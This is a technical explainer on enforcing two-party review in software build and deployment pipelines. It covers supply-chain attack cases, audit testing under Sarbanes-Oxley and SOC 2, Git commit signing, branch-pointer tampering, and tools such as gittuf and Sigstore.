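# Enforcing two-party review in build and deployment pipelines

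## How a change reaches production, and what two-party review has to guarantee

Two-party review is a software development rule that no change to a program, or to the systems that control it, takes effect until two trusted people have agreed to it. Usually one of them wrote the change and the other has read it. Some standards call the rule "two-person review". Teams also review code to catch mistakes and spread knowledge of the code, but as a security measure the rule has the narrower purpose of preventing anyone from altering the software alone. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by the Google engineers Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, describes code review as a form of multi-party authorization.

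Enforcing two-party review is harder than adopting it because reviewers read source code, while machines run a file that other programs have built from that code, stored and installed. Each of those steps has its own software and administrators, and someone who can interfere with any one of them can change what the program does without a reviewer's approval. AI developers have this problem with training data, system prompts and serving configuration as well as ordinary code.

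### From an edited line to a running program

In an invented example, a company runs a login service that keeps users signed in for 60 minutes, and an engineer wants to shorten that to 30. The edit changes one line from `SESSION_MINUTES = 60` to `SESSION_MINUTES = 30`.

The engineer saves the edit as a commit in a version control system, most often Git. A commit, known more generally as a revision, is a snapshot of every file in the repository, which stores the project's code and history. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from the data. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. Each commit also contains the hash of the commit before it, so rewriting an old commit changes the identifier of every later one.

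The engineer may also sign the commit. The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to Chen, Moody and colleagues, in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, digital signatures are used to detect unauthorized changes and authenticate the signer. A signature on a commit ties the commit to a key but doesn't show whether a second person looked at the code.

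Next the engineer uploads the commit to a hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab, which stores the repository and enforces rules on it. A branch is a named pointer to a commit, and it moves forward as work continues. The company releases its software from `main`, a protected branch, which means the platform allows changes to it only under set conditions. The engineer therefore uploads to a separate branch and opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. A colleague sees the old line beside the new one and approves the change. The platform records the approval and merges the change, so `main` now points to a commit with 30 in it.

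The merge starts the pipeline, the automated steps that test, build, publish and deploy code. A workflow, a file in the same repository, specifies what the pipeline runs, when, and with which permissions. The build turns source code into an artifact, in this case a container image, which bundles the program with the files it needs. SLSA's *Build*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, models a build as starting when a user or an automatic trigger requests it and supplies parameters. In this model, the build platform's control plane, which the requester cannot alter, fetches the initial inputs and prepares an environment. The build steps run in that environment, may fetch further dependencies, and produce the artifact. On better-protected platforms, the control plane then issues build provenance, a signed statement of which source, builder and parameters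 produced the artifact.

Build provenance is one kind of attestation, a signed text that states a claim explicitly. The signature shows only who made the claim. A bare signature on a file comes with no such text, so the signer and verifier must agree beforehand on what the key stands for, such as "built by us" or "fit for release".

The pipeline then uploads the image to a registry, which maps names to immutable artifacts. A name can later be changed to point to a different artifact. To publish, a pipeline needs a credential. This is either a stored password or key or, under trusted publishing, a short-lived identity token issued to the workflow. A deployment then assigns the image to an environment, such as production, which serves real users. At this point, an admission check can refuse any artifact that does not meet a policy. If the check accepts the image, users' sessions now end after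 half an hour.

### A single actor

Two-party review defends against one actor working alone. That actor may be a malicious employee, an outsider using an employee's stolen account, or an automated identity, such as a dependency-update bot, that is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control. Spradlin and colleagues disregard motive. They treat an outsider who uses a compromised account to deploy a backdoored program the same as a well-meaning engineer who builds from a copy with unreviewed edits, because the same controls have to stop both.

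Two-party review requires two people, but systems can only check for two accounts. An engineer with two accounts could propose a change from one and approve it from the other. SLSA describes a common version of this weakness, in which someone has a personal account and also controls a bot that may contribute or review code. An organisation can address this by barring bots from contributing or approving changes, or by requiring more human reviews whenever a bot takes part.

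Administrators are harder to constrain because they can change the review rule itself. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the hosting platforms it examined, anyone with the right to change a repository's security policy can do so alone. Such a person, or someone who stole their credentials, could suspend the review rule for a few minutes and then restore it. Two-party review of code therefore offers little protection unless two people are also needed to change the rule's settings, including its bypass list of exempt people, teams or programs.

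### Three links

For the company's users to benefit from the colleague's approval, three things have to be true together:

- **Approval to merge.** The code that two people agreed to is the code on the protected branch.
- **Merge to build.** The code on the protected branch is the code from which the builder made the artifact.
- **Build to run.** Production runs that artifact and nothing else.

The same guarantee can take the form of a condition on running artifacts. For every artifact *a* that runs in environment *E*, there must exist a source revision *r*, a list of declared inputs *d*, and two trusted persons *p* and *q*, such that:

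*p* ≠ *q*; *p* and *q* both agreed to the final state of *r*; and *a* = Build(*r*, *d*).

The build-to-run link is in the word "every": a single program in *E* without such a history makes the condition false.

SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorized to propose and approve changes. The author may be one of the two; if an outsider wrote the code, two trusted reviewers must approve it. Agreement to the final state of *r* also depends on earlier reviews, because a reviewer reads the difference between two revisions, not the whole repository. The colleague who approved 30 vouched for one line. The rest of *r* is sound only if every earlier revision, back to the day the company switched the rule on, also met the condition. SLSA therefore counts a control's continuity from a specific starting revision, does not cover earlier ones, and restarts the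 count after any lapse.

The merged revision can also differ from the approved one even when nothing has gone wrong. At a busy company, other changes may land between approval and merge, so the platform creates a combined revision that nobody has read as a whole. SLSA discusses teams that collect approved changes on a buffer branch and merge them in a batch. No reviewer can approve the resulting revision in advance, so the platform must instead attest that it equals the approved changes applied in sequence, with nothing added or removed.

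The declared inputs *d* are everything that goes into the build besides the source: libraries, compiler, command and settings. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that provenance list an identifier and a version, such as a hash, for each input, because a name alone could later refer to different content. Most companies build on large amounts of outside code, and declaring an input does not mean that two employees have read it. The condition covers the decision to use a given version of that code, provided the decision is recorded in the reviewed source.

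The direct way to check that *a* = Build(*r*, *d*) is to repeat the build and compare the results bit for bit. Spradlin and colleagues consider this impractical at deployment, because builds often take minutes or hours, while the decision to admit an artifact must often be made within milliseconds. Some builds also produce slightly different output each time. Internally, Google trusts a build service that signs the provenance with a key only that service can use. Debian and other open-source projects use independent rebuilders whose results a verifier can compare.

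### How one broken link defeats the others

Suppose the hosting platform keeps an approval valid after the author changes the proposal. The colleague approves a value of 30, but the author changes it to 43,200 before the merge, which keeps a stolen session alive for a month. The builder compiles the merged line correctly, the provenance names the right repository and branch, and the admission check accepts the image. Every later control works, yet a line that only one person has seen reaches production. Because a proposal can change after someone approves it, the remedy is a setting that cancels approvals whenever the proposal changes.

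In 2003, an attacker tried to get unapproved code into Linux by changing a copy of its source directly. The developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper, where each change had a pointer to the record of its approval, and maintained a clone in another system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), the developer Larry McVoy noticed on November 5 that a change in the clone had no such pointer. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and added two lines that resembled an error check. Where a programmer would normally write `== 0` to test whether a user's ID was zero, the attacker had written `= 0`, which sets the ID to zero and gives the calling program full control of the machine. The change never reached the master copy. McVoy noticed it because the pointer was missing, and a casual reading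 of the code would probably not have caught it.

The merge-to-build link can fail if the person who requests a build may also choose compiler options. Some options redefine values in the code, so `main` can correctly contain 30 while the image contains 43,200. In that case the review missed nothing and production runs exactly what the official builder made, but the company wrongly assumed that the source alone determines the artifact. Either the builder must set such parameters itself, or the verifier must compare the parameters recorded in the provenance with the values it expects.

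*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler can insert malicious code that does not appear in the source it compiles. Thompson altered a C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program also accepted a password known to Thompson. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source and put both alterations back whenever someone rebuilt it. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain it. Two honest reviewers could therefore read all the source code of the login program and the compiler without finding the backdoor.

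Thompson's example also shows a limit of the condition: *a* = Build(*r*, *d*) can hold even when the compiler is poisoned, as long as the compiler is a properly declared input. Declaration opens the choice of compiler to review and helps an investigator afterwards, but it does not make the compiler trustworthy. SLSA's partial answer is to treat build tools as artifacts whose own provenance someone must verify, but the same problem then applies to the tools that built them.

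The build-to-run link fails if someone with rights over the production machines can start their own image, leaving the one built faithfully from approved code unused in the registry. Checking who requested the deployment is not enough, because that person may be the attacker or may have made a mistake. Spradlin and colleagues advise also verifying the artifact at a choke point that all deployment requests must pass through, and configuring the machines to refuse requests from anywhere else.

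Two gaps remain even with a sound choke point. First, if the login service reads its session length from a configuration file at start-up, anyone who can edit that file can set it to 43,200 without a new build, so configuration needs the same review as code. Second, last year's image, which contains the value 60, still satisfies the condition because two people agreed to that revision at the time. To prevent a return to old, vulnerable versions, a company has to add a rule about the age of images.

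### Stated, enforced and verifiable review

A company can have two-party review in three senses. It may have a stated rule, such as a handbook requirement that a second person read every change. Engineers may follow this rule, but nothing stops one who doesn't. It may have an enforced rule, where the hosting platform blocks unapproved pull requests from being merged. Or it may have verifiable review, where someone other than the platform can check that the required people approved a particular revision.

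Most of the practical gain comes from enforcing the rule rather than just stating it, but everyone else still has to trust the platform that enforces it. *Towards verifiable web-based code review systems* (Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues) points out that review servers keep the review history in a local database, which later steps such as the build can barely access, if at all. A malicious server could hide a negative review or ignore the required number of approvals, and signed commits would not reveal this because they protect the code, not the review. Git also does not sign branch pointers, so a malicious server can present an older commit, or one from another branch, that passes every signature check (*gittuf a signed log for git refs*, 2026).

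Settings also drift. SLSA objects to trusting a platform because of its access rules, since "these configurations are almost impossible to get right and keep right", and asks for attestations about each artifact instead. Without trustworthy evidence of review, a deployment environment cannot refuse unreviewed code.

How much an attestation proves depends on who signs it. If the hosting platform signs, outsiders can detect later tampering, but they still have to trust that the record was accurate when it was signed. Two research systems reduce that dependence by having developers sign with their own keys. Afzali and colleagues' SecureReview is a browser extension that signs each review and stores it in the repository, which takes under half a second and adds at most 2 kilobytes per commit. Yelgundhalli and colleagues' gittuf keeps a signed log of branch updates and approvals that every developer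 can verify, and it can require several people to approve a policy change. In tests on repositories as large as Git's and Kubernetes's, gittuf added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each upload. Overhead this low is evidently not the reason verifiable review is rare.

### What the rule does not promise

Two trusted people who act together satisfy the condition, and so does one attacker who has stolen two people's accounts. SLSA lists collusion among the threats it does not address, and suggests that organisations may ask for additional or more senior reviewers, with diminishing returns. The rule makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to recruit, deceive or impersonate a second person.

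A platform cannot make a reviewer attentive. SLSA also does not address reviewers who approve without reading, or who read carefully but miss a disguised flaw. If the two lines from 2003 had arrived in an ordinary pull request, a tired colleague might well have approved them, and all three links would have held. A platform can at least show reviewers what they are approving. If a change replaces an image file and the screen shows only a difference in binary data, even a conscientious reviewer cannot judge it, so SLSA recommends displaying the image and its embedded metadata.

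## Change-management controls and how auditors test them, from 2002

Rules about who may change software entered US law through accounting legislation. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a), reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include management's assessment of the company's internal controls over financial reporting, which are the procedures behind its published figures. Section 404(b), reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012), requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

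Neither subsection mentions software. It became part of the audit because programs produce most of the figures in a company's accounts, and auditors have to decide how far to rely on those programs.

### From the accounts to the code

Suppose a bank's program calculates the interest on every loan. An auditor can recalculate many loans by hand, or test the program once and rely on it for the rest of the year. Relying on a single test makes sense only if nobody could have changed the program since then without permission. To audit the interest figure this way, the auditor therefore needs evidence about changes to the code.

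Auditors call the controls that supply this evidence IT general controls. They cover program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and a weakness in them casts doubt on every automated calculation on the same systems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors, sets the auditing rules. Under its *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, auditors can generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one, but only if the IT general controls are effective. The IT risks listed in its *Auditing Standard No. 12* include unauthorized program changes and access that exceeds what people need for their duties, and so breaks down the segregation of duties.

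Segregation of duties, or separation of duties, means that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. In software, it traditionally meant that developers wrote the code and a separate operations team installed it. This also involves two people, but it can be much weaker than two-party review because the operator may install whatever package a developer hands over without reviewing or approving its contents.

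Section 404 covers only controls that affect financial reporting, as the PCAOB's *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* explains. It would usually cover controls over an AI developer's billing code. It would cover controls over model-training code, or over the login service from the earlier example, only if a fault there could materially distort the accounts. Section 404 does not apply to a private company that files no annual reports with the SEC.

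Many companies that do file need no auditor's attestation. According to PolicyRisk's April 2026 copy of the statute, the exemption covers "emerging growth companies", a category for newer public companies, and those below the SEC's "accelerated filer" thresholds. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to widen it. According to Goodwin Procter's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, only companies whose public float (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) had reached $2 billion for two consecutive years would still need the attestation. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, wrote that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would then be exempt.

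### What the standards ask for

Companies outside section 404 often face similar demands from customers, who ask for a SOC 2 report. For this report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The criterion on changes, available in Cloudaware's *CC8.1 The entity authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves*, is a single sentence that covers changes to software, data, infrastructure and procedures, from authorization through implementation.

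CC8.1 requires approval, but it does not require the approver to be someone other than the author, or require the platform to block unapproved changes. Each company writes its own control to meet the criterion, such as "a second engineer approves every pull request", and the accountant tests that control. Two companies can receive favourable reports even if one enforces two-party review on its hosting platform and the other has a manager sign a weekly list of changes.

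NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is more specific. US federal agencies use this catalog for their systems, and many other organisations adopt it voluntarily. Its companion, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, sets a baseline of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency starts from the baseline for its system and may adjust it for documented reasons. The table lists the controls closest to two-party review. The baselines shown for controls marked CM match two outside listings, myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* and Open Security Architecture.

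| Control | What the organisation must do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that different people must hold, and set access rights to match | Moderate, High |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review proposed changes of the types it has designated, approve or reject them, and keep records | Moderate, High |
| CM-3(1), automated prohibition of changes | Among other things, block changes until the designated approvals arrive | High |
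| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define and enforce who has the physical and logical access to make changes | Low, Moderate, High |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Require two authorized people for the privileged commands or other actions it selects | None |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization | Require two qualified people to approve and implement changes to the components it selects | None |

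The two dual-authorization controls are the only ones in the table that explicitly require two people, and no baseline includes either. A system on the High baseline must block changes until it receives the designated approvals, but the agency chooses the approvers. AC-5 requires separation only of the duties that the agency has identified. An agency could meet the wording of CM-3 with a single approver who also writes code, unless it had listed writing and approving as duties to separate.

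CM-5(4) requires more than a second person's signature. NIST explains that both people must have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and that both are accountable for it. The phrase "two qualified individuals" does not settle whether an AI agent's approval could satisfy an auditor. AC-3(2) would suit a different task, such as editing the bypass list. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* says organisations should consider rotating the pair to reduce the risk of collusion, and should weigh the danger of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.

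Small organisations may not have enough staff to separate duties. NIST lets them substitute more frequent auditing, targeted training or stronger personnel screening, and the PCAOB accepts alternative controls at small companies if the auditor finds them effective. These substitutes may deter an unapproved change or expose it later, but they don't stop one person from making it.

The current version of the catalog is Release 5.2.0, which NIST (2025) issued on August 27, 2025 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. It was meant to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable. It added one control, SA-24, and two enhancements, SA-15(13) and SI-2(7), and revised SI-7(12). NIST's list of changes includes none of the controls in the table, and NIST did not change the baselines, so dual authorization remains optional.

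### How an auditor tests the control

Suppose the login company tells its auditor that a second engineer approved every change of the past year. The auditor first assesses the design of the control, which means checking whether it would prevent an unapproved change if everyone followed it. The auditor usually does this with a walkthrough, following one change, such as the edit from 60 minutes to 30, from the first commit to production and questioning the staff at each step.

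Auditors then test whether the control worked in practice. The PCAOB ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and performing the control again. Asking staff is not enough on its own, and auditors may not infer that a control worked from a lack of errors in the accounts.

To inspect records, the auditor first needs a complete list of the changes that reached production. It is better to compile this list from production records than from merged pull requests, because a change that bypassed the process has no pull request and the auditor could never select it. AS 2201 mentions one such production record, a report of when the programs in production were compiled, and the login company could supply a log of every image its machines had started. The auditor must also find out how the company made the list. The Center for Audit Quality (2019),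 an auditors' industry body, lists the reliability of company-produced data and reports among the things auditors have to understand.

The auditor picks a sample from the list. AS 2201 sets no sample size, and the evidence needed rises with the risk. For each selected change, the auditor traces the image back to its source revision, finds the pull request and checks that the author and the approver are different people. The approval has to come before the deployment and apply to the version that shipped. An auditor who checked only that an approval existed would pass the change in the earlier example, where the author replaced 30 with 43,200 after a colleague had approved the pull request.

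If a sampled change has no approval, the auditor evaluates the control as a whole, which under AS 2201 can still count as effective despite some deviations. That tolerance is reasonable in accounting, where a few missed approvals seldom distort a company's results. It is a poor fit for a security rule, because an attacker can succeed with a single unapproved change.

When the hosting platform enforces approval automatically, the auditor tests that it refuses one unapproved merge, then inspects the settings, the bypass list and the list of people who can alter either. One test is enough because the platform should refuse other unapproved merges for as long as its settings stay the same. In later years the auditor may skip the test after verifying that the control has not changed since it was last tested, a method called benchmarking. Benchmarking is allowed only while the general controls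 over program changes, access and operations remain effective and auditors continue to test them. The PCAOB also notes that an automated control may depend on separate files and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. A required approval depends on its bypass list in the same way.

Branch protection is itself a control over program changes, so an auditor cannot use it as proof that its own settings stayed the same. The auditor needs separate evidence, such as a log of setting changes that the platform's administrators cannot edit.

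### What a sample of 25 can find

If a fraction p of all changes lacks approval, and the auditor picks n changes at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one unapproved change is approximately:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of changes are unapproved, an auditor who samples 25 has a 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, chance of finding at least one. If 5% are unapproved, the chance is about 72%. At a company that makes 10,000 changes a year, a 1% rate means 100 unapproved changes, and the auditor would miss all of them more than three-quarters of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to sample 299 changes. A clean sample of 25 is therefore weak evidence that changes are being approved. Even if 11% of all changes lacked approval, about one such sample in twenty would show no problem.

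Sampling works best against carelessness, because careless people skip reviews repeatedly, while a deliberate attacker may need only one change. If one change in 10,000 bypassed review, a sample of 25 would have a 0.25% chance of including it. The attacker could make about 270 such changes before the auditor had an even chance of selecting one. AS 2201 has auditors vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable, but a sample of the same size has the same odds whenever the auditor draws it. Even after selecting a bad change, the auditor might not recognise it, because an attacker who approved it from a second account would leave a record that looked normal.

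Testing the configuration is more useful against such an attacker because a setting applies to all 10,000 changes at once. If the platform blocks unapproved merges, the bypass list is empty, and nobody altered the rule during the year, the auditor can rule out a merge without a recorded approval instead of relying on luck to find one. The last condition takes the most work to establish. Inspecting the settings in December would not show that an administrator suspended the rule for five minutes in March, so the auditor needs the log of setting changes for the whole period, which is usually short enough to read in full.

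A company can also avoid sampling by having a program compare every production change with its approval. Google did this for some Sarbanes-Oxley checks with Binary Authorization for Borg, its deployment-time check. The chance of detecting an unapproved change then depends on whether the lists of changes and approvals are complete and the approvals are genuine. Under CM-3(7), a related enhancement in NIST's catalog, an organisation reviews its systems for unauthorized changes at set intervals or after set events. This enhancement is also absent from the baselines.

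### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Customers of the login company usually cannot run these tests themselves, so they rely on an auditor's report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months, and describes the tests and their results. A company could switch on required approvals the day before a Type 1 examination and receive a favourable report. Under PCAOB standards, a report without tests likewise gives a company's financial auditor no evidence that an outside provider's controls operated effectively.

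Type 2 reports have limits too. AS 2201 directs auditors to consider the period a report covers, the applications and controls in its scope, and the test results. A report on an AI company's customer-facing service might leave out the systems that train its models. If much time has passed since the tests, the financial auditor also has to ask whether the provider's controls have changed.

Some controls are also left to the customer. The Type 2 report from ContractPodAi (2025), a contract-software company, has a section on "complementary user entity controls", which the provider's customers must operate themselves. Similarly, a favourable report on a hosting platform can show that it manages its own changes well, but each customer still has to turn on required approvals for its own repositories.

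### What company filings reveal

Annual filings are a poor measure of how often change controls fail. Management cannot call the company's internal control effective if it has a material weakness, which is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. Alston & Bird's *Critical Audit Matters Disclosure Implicates Information Technology and Security* (2019) reported that auditors had treated weaknesses in certain IT controls as material weaknesses.

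A count of these disclosures would still miss most of what matters for two-party review. Auditors do not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and they judge severity by the possible effect on the accounts. The login company could let engineers merge their own changes all year and disclose nothing if the service did not affect its financial figures. A company can also have a material weakness without a single bad change, because severity depends on the misstatement a deficiency could allow, even if none has occurred.

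## What signed commits prove about review, from 2012

A Git commit records an author's name and, since version 1.7.9 was released in 2012, can also carry a digital signature. Anyone with the right public key can check the signature without relying on the hosting platform. The signature is evidence of who made the commit, but two-party review also depends on who approved it.

### What a commit contains

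A commit contains the hash of its tree (the snapshot of the project's files), the hashes of its parent commits, an author line, a committer line and a message. The author and committer are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that someone else wrote.

Git copies the author and committer names from settings on the developer's own computer and does not check them. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, therefore treats the author's name as only a claim. GitHub can make a false name more convincing because it links commits to accounts by email address. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, note that the impersonated developer's profile then appears on a commit they know nothing about. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* recounts that in March 2021 someone pushed two commits to PHP's source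 code under the names of two of its developers.

Git signs everything in a commit except the signature itself, which it stores as an extra header. The signed text includes the hashes of the tree and the parents, so the signature covers every file and the whole earlier history. Changing a file or the author line makes the signature invalid. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, showed that the same signed content can have several valid commit hashes. A list of blocked hashes can therefore miss a copy of a bad commit, but a dependency pinned to a full hash still gets the original content.

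A valid signature proves that someone holding a particular private key produced this exact content. To identify that person, the verifier needs a trustworthy list of keys and their owners, which Git does not provide. Even with such a list, the signature identifies only one of the two people the review rule requires. It also doesn't show that anyone meant `main` to point to the commit, since developers sign abandoned experiments the same way as finished code.

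### Whose signature ends up on `main`

Suppose the engineer at the login company makes two commits, one that shortens the session to 30 minutes and one that updates a test. The engineer signs both and opens a pull request, and a colleague approves it. The company uses squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into a single new commit on `main`.

The engineer's signatures cannot carry over because they cover two other commits, and GitHub does not have the engineer's private key to sign the new one. GitHub creates the new commit with the engineer as author and GitHub as committer, and signs it with its own key. The engineer wrote the change on `main` and the colleague approved it, but neither signed the commit.

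GitHub still marks the commit "Verified", which means that GitHub could cryptographically verify its signature, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. Here, the signature shows that GitHub made the commit. It is not evidence that the colleague approved it, because GitHub also signs edits that one person makes alone in its web interface.

An ordinary merge keeps the engineer's two signed commits in the history and adds a merge commit. GitHub's "rebase and merge" option replaces them with modified, unsigned copies. GitHub's signing rules have also changed. According to a 2021 edition of its *About commit signature verification*, the platform did not then sign a squash merge if someone other than the pull request's author performed it. An old commit may therefore lack the mark only because a colleague performed the merge.

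Administrators can require signed commits on a protected branch, a setting that GitHub added to its API in *Preview required commit signatures for Protected Branches API* (2018). The setting does not guarantee that the authors signed their work. In *(Un)signed commits*, Mergify, which sells merge automation, describes reporting to GitHub that a pull request full of unsigned commits could still be squash-merged into such a branch. GitHub replied that it allowed this because the result was a single commit signed with GitHub's own key. A company that wants every author's signature on `main` has to disable squash merging for the repository. GitLab's *Update and clarify signed commits behavior* recommends squash merging for contributors who cannot sign, which makes sense if the aim is only for every commit to have some signature.

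The mark also records a past check. GitHub's *persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) describes a change that keeps a commit "Verified" once it passes, even if the key's owner later revokes the key. Without this change, years of legitimate commits could lose their marks whenever a developer left or changed keys. But a malicious commit made with a stolen key also keeps its mark, so an investigator has to compare the recorded time of verification with the time of the theft.

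*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) calls GitHub a single point of trust for every project it hosts, because GitHub signs so much on its users' behalf. Guix, a software distribution, keeps a list of authorized keys in its repository and checks each commit's signature against the list in the parent commit. *Towards adding verifiability to web-based Git repositories*, by Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues, presents a browser extension that lets people sign commits they make through a platform's website. Either method can replace the platform's signature with one person's, which doesn't show that anyone else reviewed the commit.

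### Valid signatures on the wrong branch

Signatures protect commits but not the branch pointers that select them. In December 2015, Torres warned Git's developers in *[RFC] Malicously tampering git metadata?* that an attacker could exploit this even if every user signed every commit. In 2016, Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues described the problem in full in *On omitting commits and committing omissions* and confirmed it on GitHub, GitLab and a standard Git server.

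"On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions" describes three kinds of tampering with Git metadata. A "teleport" makes a branch point to a commit from elsewhere, such as an unreviewed experiment. A "rollback" returns a branch to an older commit, removing later security fixes. A deletion hides a branch or a release. The attacker may control the server, intercept a developer's connection to it, or be a developer with write access.

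A teleport can also outlast the tampering. If a developer fetches the altered `main` and merges it with new work, the experiment becomes part of the project's history under that developer's signature, even though neither the developer nor the experiment's author agreed to release it.

Adding the branch's name to each signed commit would expose some teleports but no rollbacks, because the older commit did belong to the branch. Git's remedy is the push certificate, a signed statement of where a developer moved a branch. Torres-Arias and colleagues found it insufficient because a malicious server can withhold certificates or replay old ones along with an old history.

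Their design is a signed log stored in the repository. With each push, the developer adds a signed entry containing the branch's name, its new commit and the hash of the previous log entry. Anyone who fetches the branch checks that it matches the latest entry. Each fetch also leaves a random number in the repository for the next entry to include. If the server hides an update from one developer, the hidden entry will lack that developer's number, so the developer will detect the deception if the server later reveals the entry.

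On five popular repositories, the log increased storage by 0.009% to 6.5%. Pushes took about 1.6 to 2 seconds longer, and fetches took about 1.7 to 2.1 seconds longer. The researchers attributed most of the delay to extra network connections, which they expected to disappear if Git adopted the design. The log only protects against attackers who don't have a trusted developer's key. If only some developers use it, an attacker can still tamper with whatever the others have added since the last entry.

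### Signing the approval

The log records who moved a branch, but not who agreed to the change. SecureReview, a different browser extension from the one for signing website commits, records that agreement by having reviewers sign their reviews. gittuf combines both kinds of evidence, so a verifier can check whether each branch movement had the approvals it required.

gittuf stores approvals in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed statements about steps in making software. An in-toto statement about a build can name the source commit, but it does not establish that the commit was legitimately on `main`. gittuf's log supplies that fact. Its approval statement, as Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe it, contains three things:

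- the branch that will change
- the commit it points to before the change
- the hash of the complete file tree that should result

If the colleague approves a session length of 30 and the author then changes it to 43,200, the resulting tree has a different hash, and verification fails. The statement names the tree because Git can compute its hash before the merge. The final commit's hash can't be known in advance because it depends on details such as the time of creation. Because the approval names the tree, it can also survive a squash merge that discards the author's signatures. Naming the starting commit prevents someone from reusing an old approval to return the branch to an earlier version. However, if another change reaches `main` first, the approval no longer matches and the colleague must sign again.

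The repository's owners write the rules into signed policy files. A rule might require signatures from two of Alice, Bob and Carol for any change to `main`. If Alice signs the approval, Bob or Carol must sign the log entry for the push. Each developer's software checks the entry against the policy in force at the time, so revoking a key later does not invalidate earlier work. If the software finds a violation, any developer with push access can revoke the entry and restore the last valid files.

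The low average overhead reported earlier depends on the rules. Checking 1,000 pushes to Git's own repository took 1.5 seconds. For Kubernetes, it took 22 seconds with a rule for the main branch alone, and 413 seconds with additional rules for 30 sets of files. A developer who fetches often would hardly notice the delay, but verifying a long history on a fresh build machine might be noticeably slow.

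gittuf still depends on several assumptions. New users must get the owners' first keys through a trustworthy channel, or accept the ones they see on first contact. Fewer owners than the policy's threshold may be compromised. Everyone who pushes has to use gittuf, since it cannot log other people's pushes as they happen. It also counts keys, so the owners must make sure that one person does not hold two of the keys in a rule. Finally, Yelgundhalli and colleagues exclude a server that keeps serving old data, because developers who talk to each other would soon notice. That is less reassuring for an unattended pipeline.

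gittuf remains awkward to use with a hosting platform day to day. It has an app that records approvals given on GitHub, but when someone clicks the merge button, GitHub updates the branch without using a key that gittuf's policy accepts. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* proposes that platforms hold such a key and sign log entries for their users. Developers could then keep their existing habits, but they would have to trust the platform to report honestly who clicked. The Open Source Security Foundation has since moved gittuf from "sandbox" to "incubating" status, as announced in its *From Sandbox to Incubating*.

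### Signing with a login

All these designs need developers to look after private keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Its tool for Git commits, Gitsign, works as follows:

1. Gitsign creates a temporary key, and the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. The provider issues a token that identifies the developer.
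3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate linking that identity to the temporary key.
4. Gitsign signs the commit and adds a record to a public, append-only log, so that others can verify the signature after the certificate expires.

The developer no longer has a key to lose, but the signature is now only as secure as the account. An attacker who takes over the login can obtain a genuine certificate in the developer's name, and a dishonest identity provider could do so for any of its users. If developers sign with the same GitHub account that they use to push code, an attacker who steals that account can do both. Signing with a separate company login, protected by a hardware security key, restores some of the separation between pushing and signing. The verifier must also check that the certificate names an expected person and provider. Ginesin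 warns that Git's built-in verification command does not check this.

Pipelines can sign build provenance with the same identity model, so a compromised pipeline can put a valid attestation on a malicious package.

### How many developers sign

Mockus scanned 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Most of the people named as authors in signed commits had not signed anything themselves. Of 62.6 million distinct authors, 50.3% appeared only on commits signed with a platform's key or another shared key, and 49% appeared on no signed commits. Only 0.74% were linked to a personal key. Mockus traced only keys in the older PGP format, which accounts for about 99% of signatures, so the 0.74% figure misses some people who sign with SSH keys. Sigstore and other certificate-based signatures together made up 0.02% of signatures.

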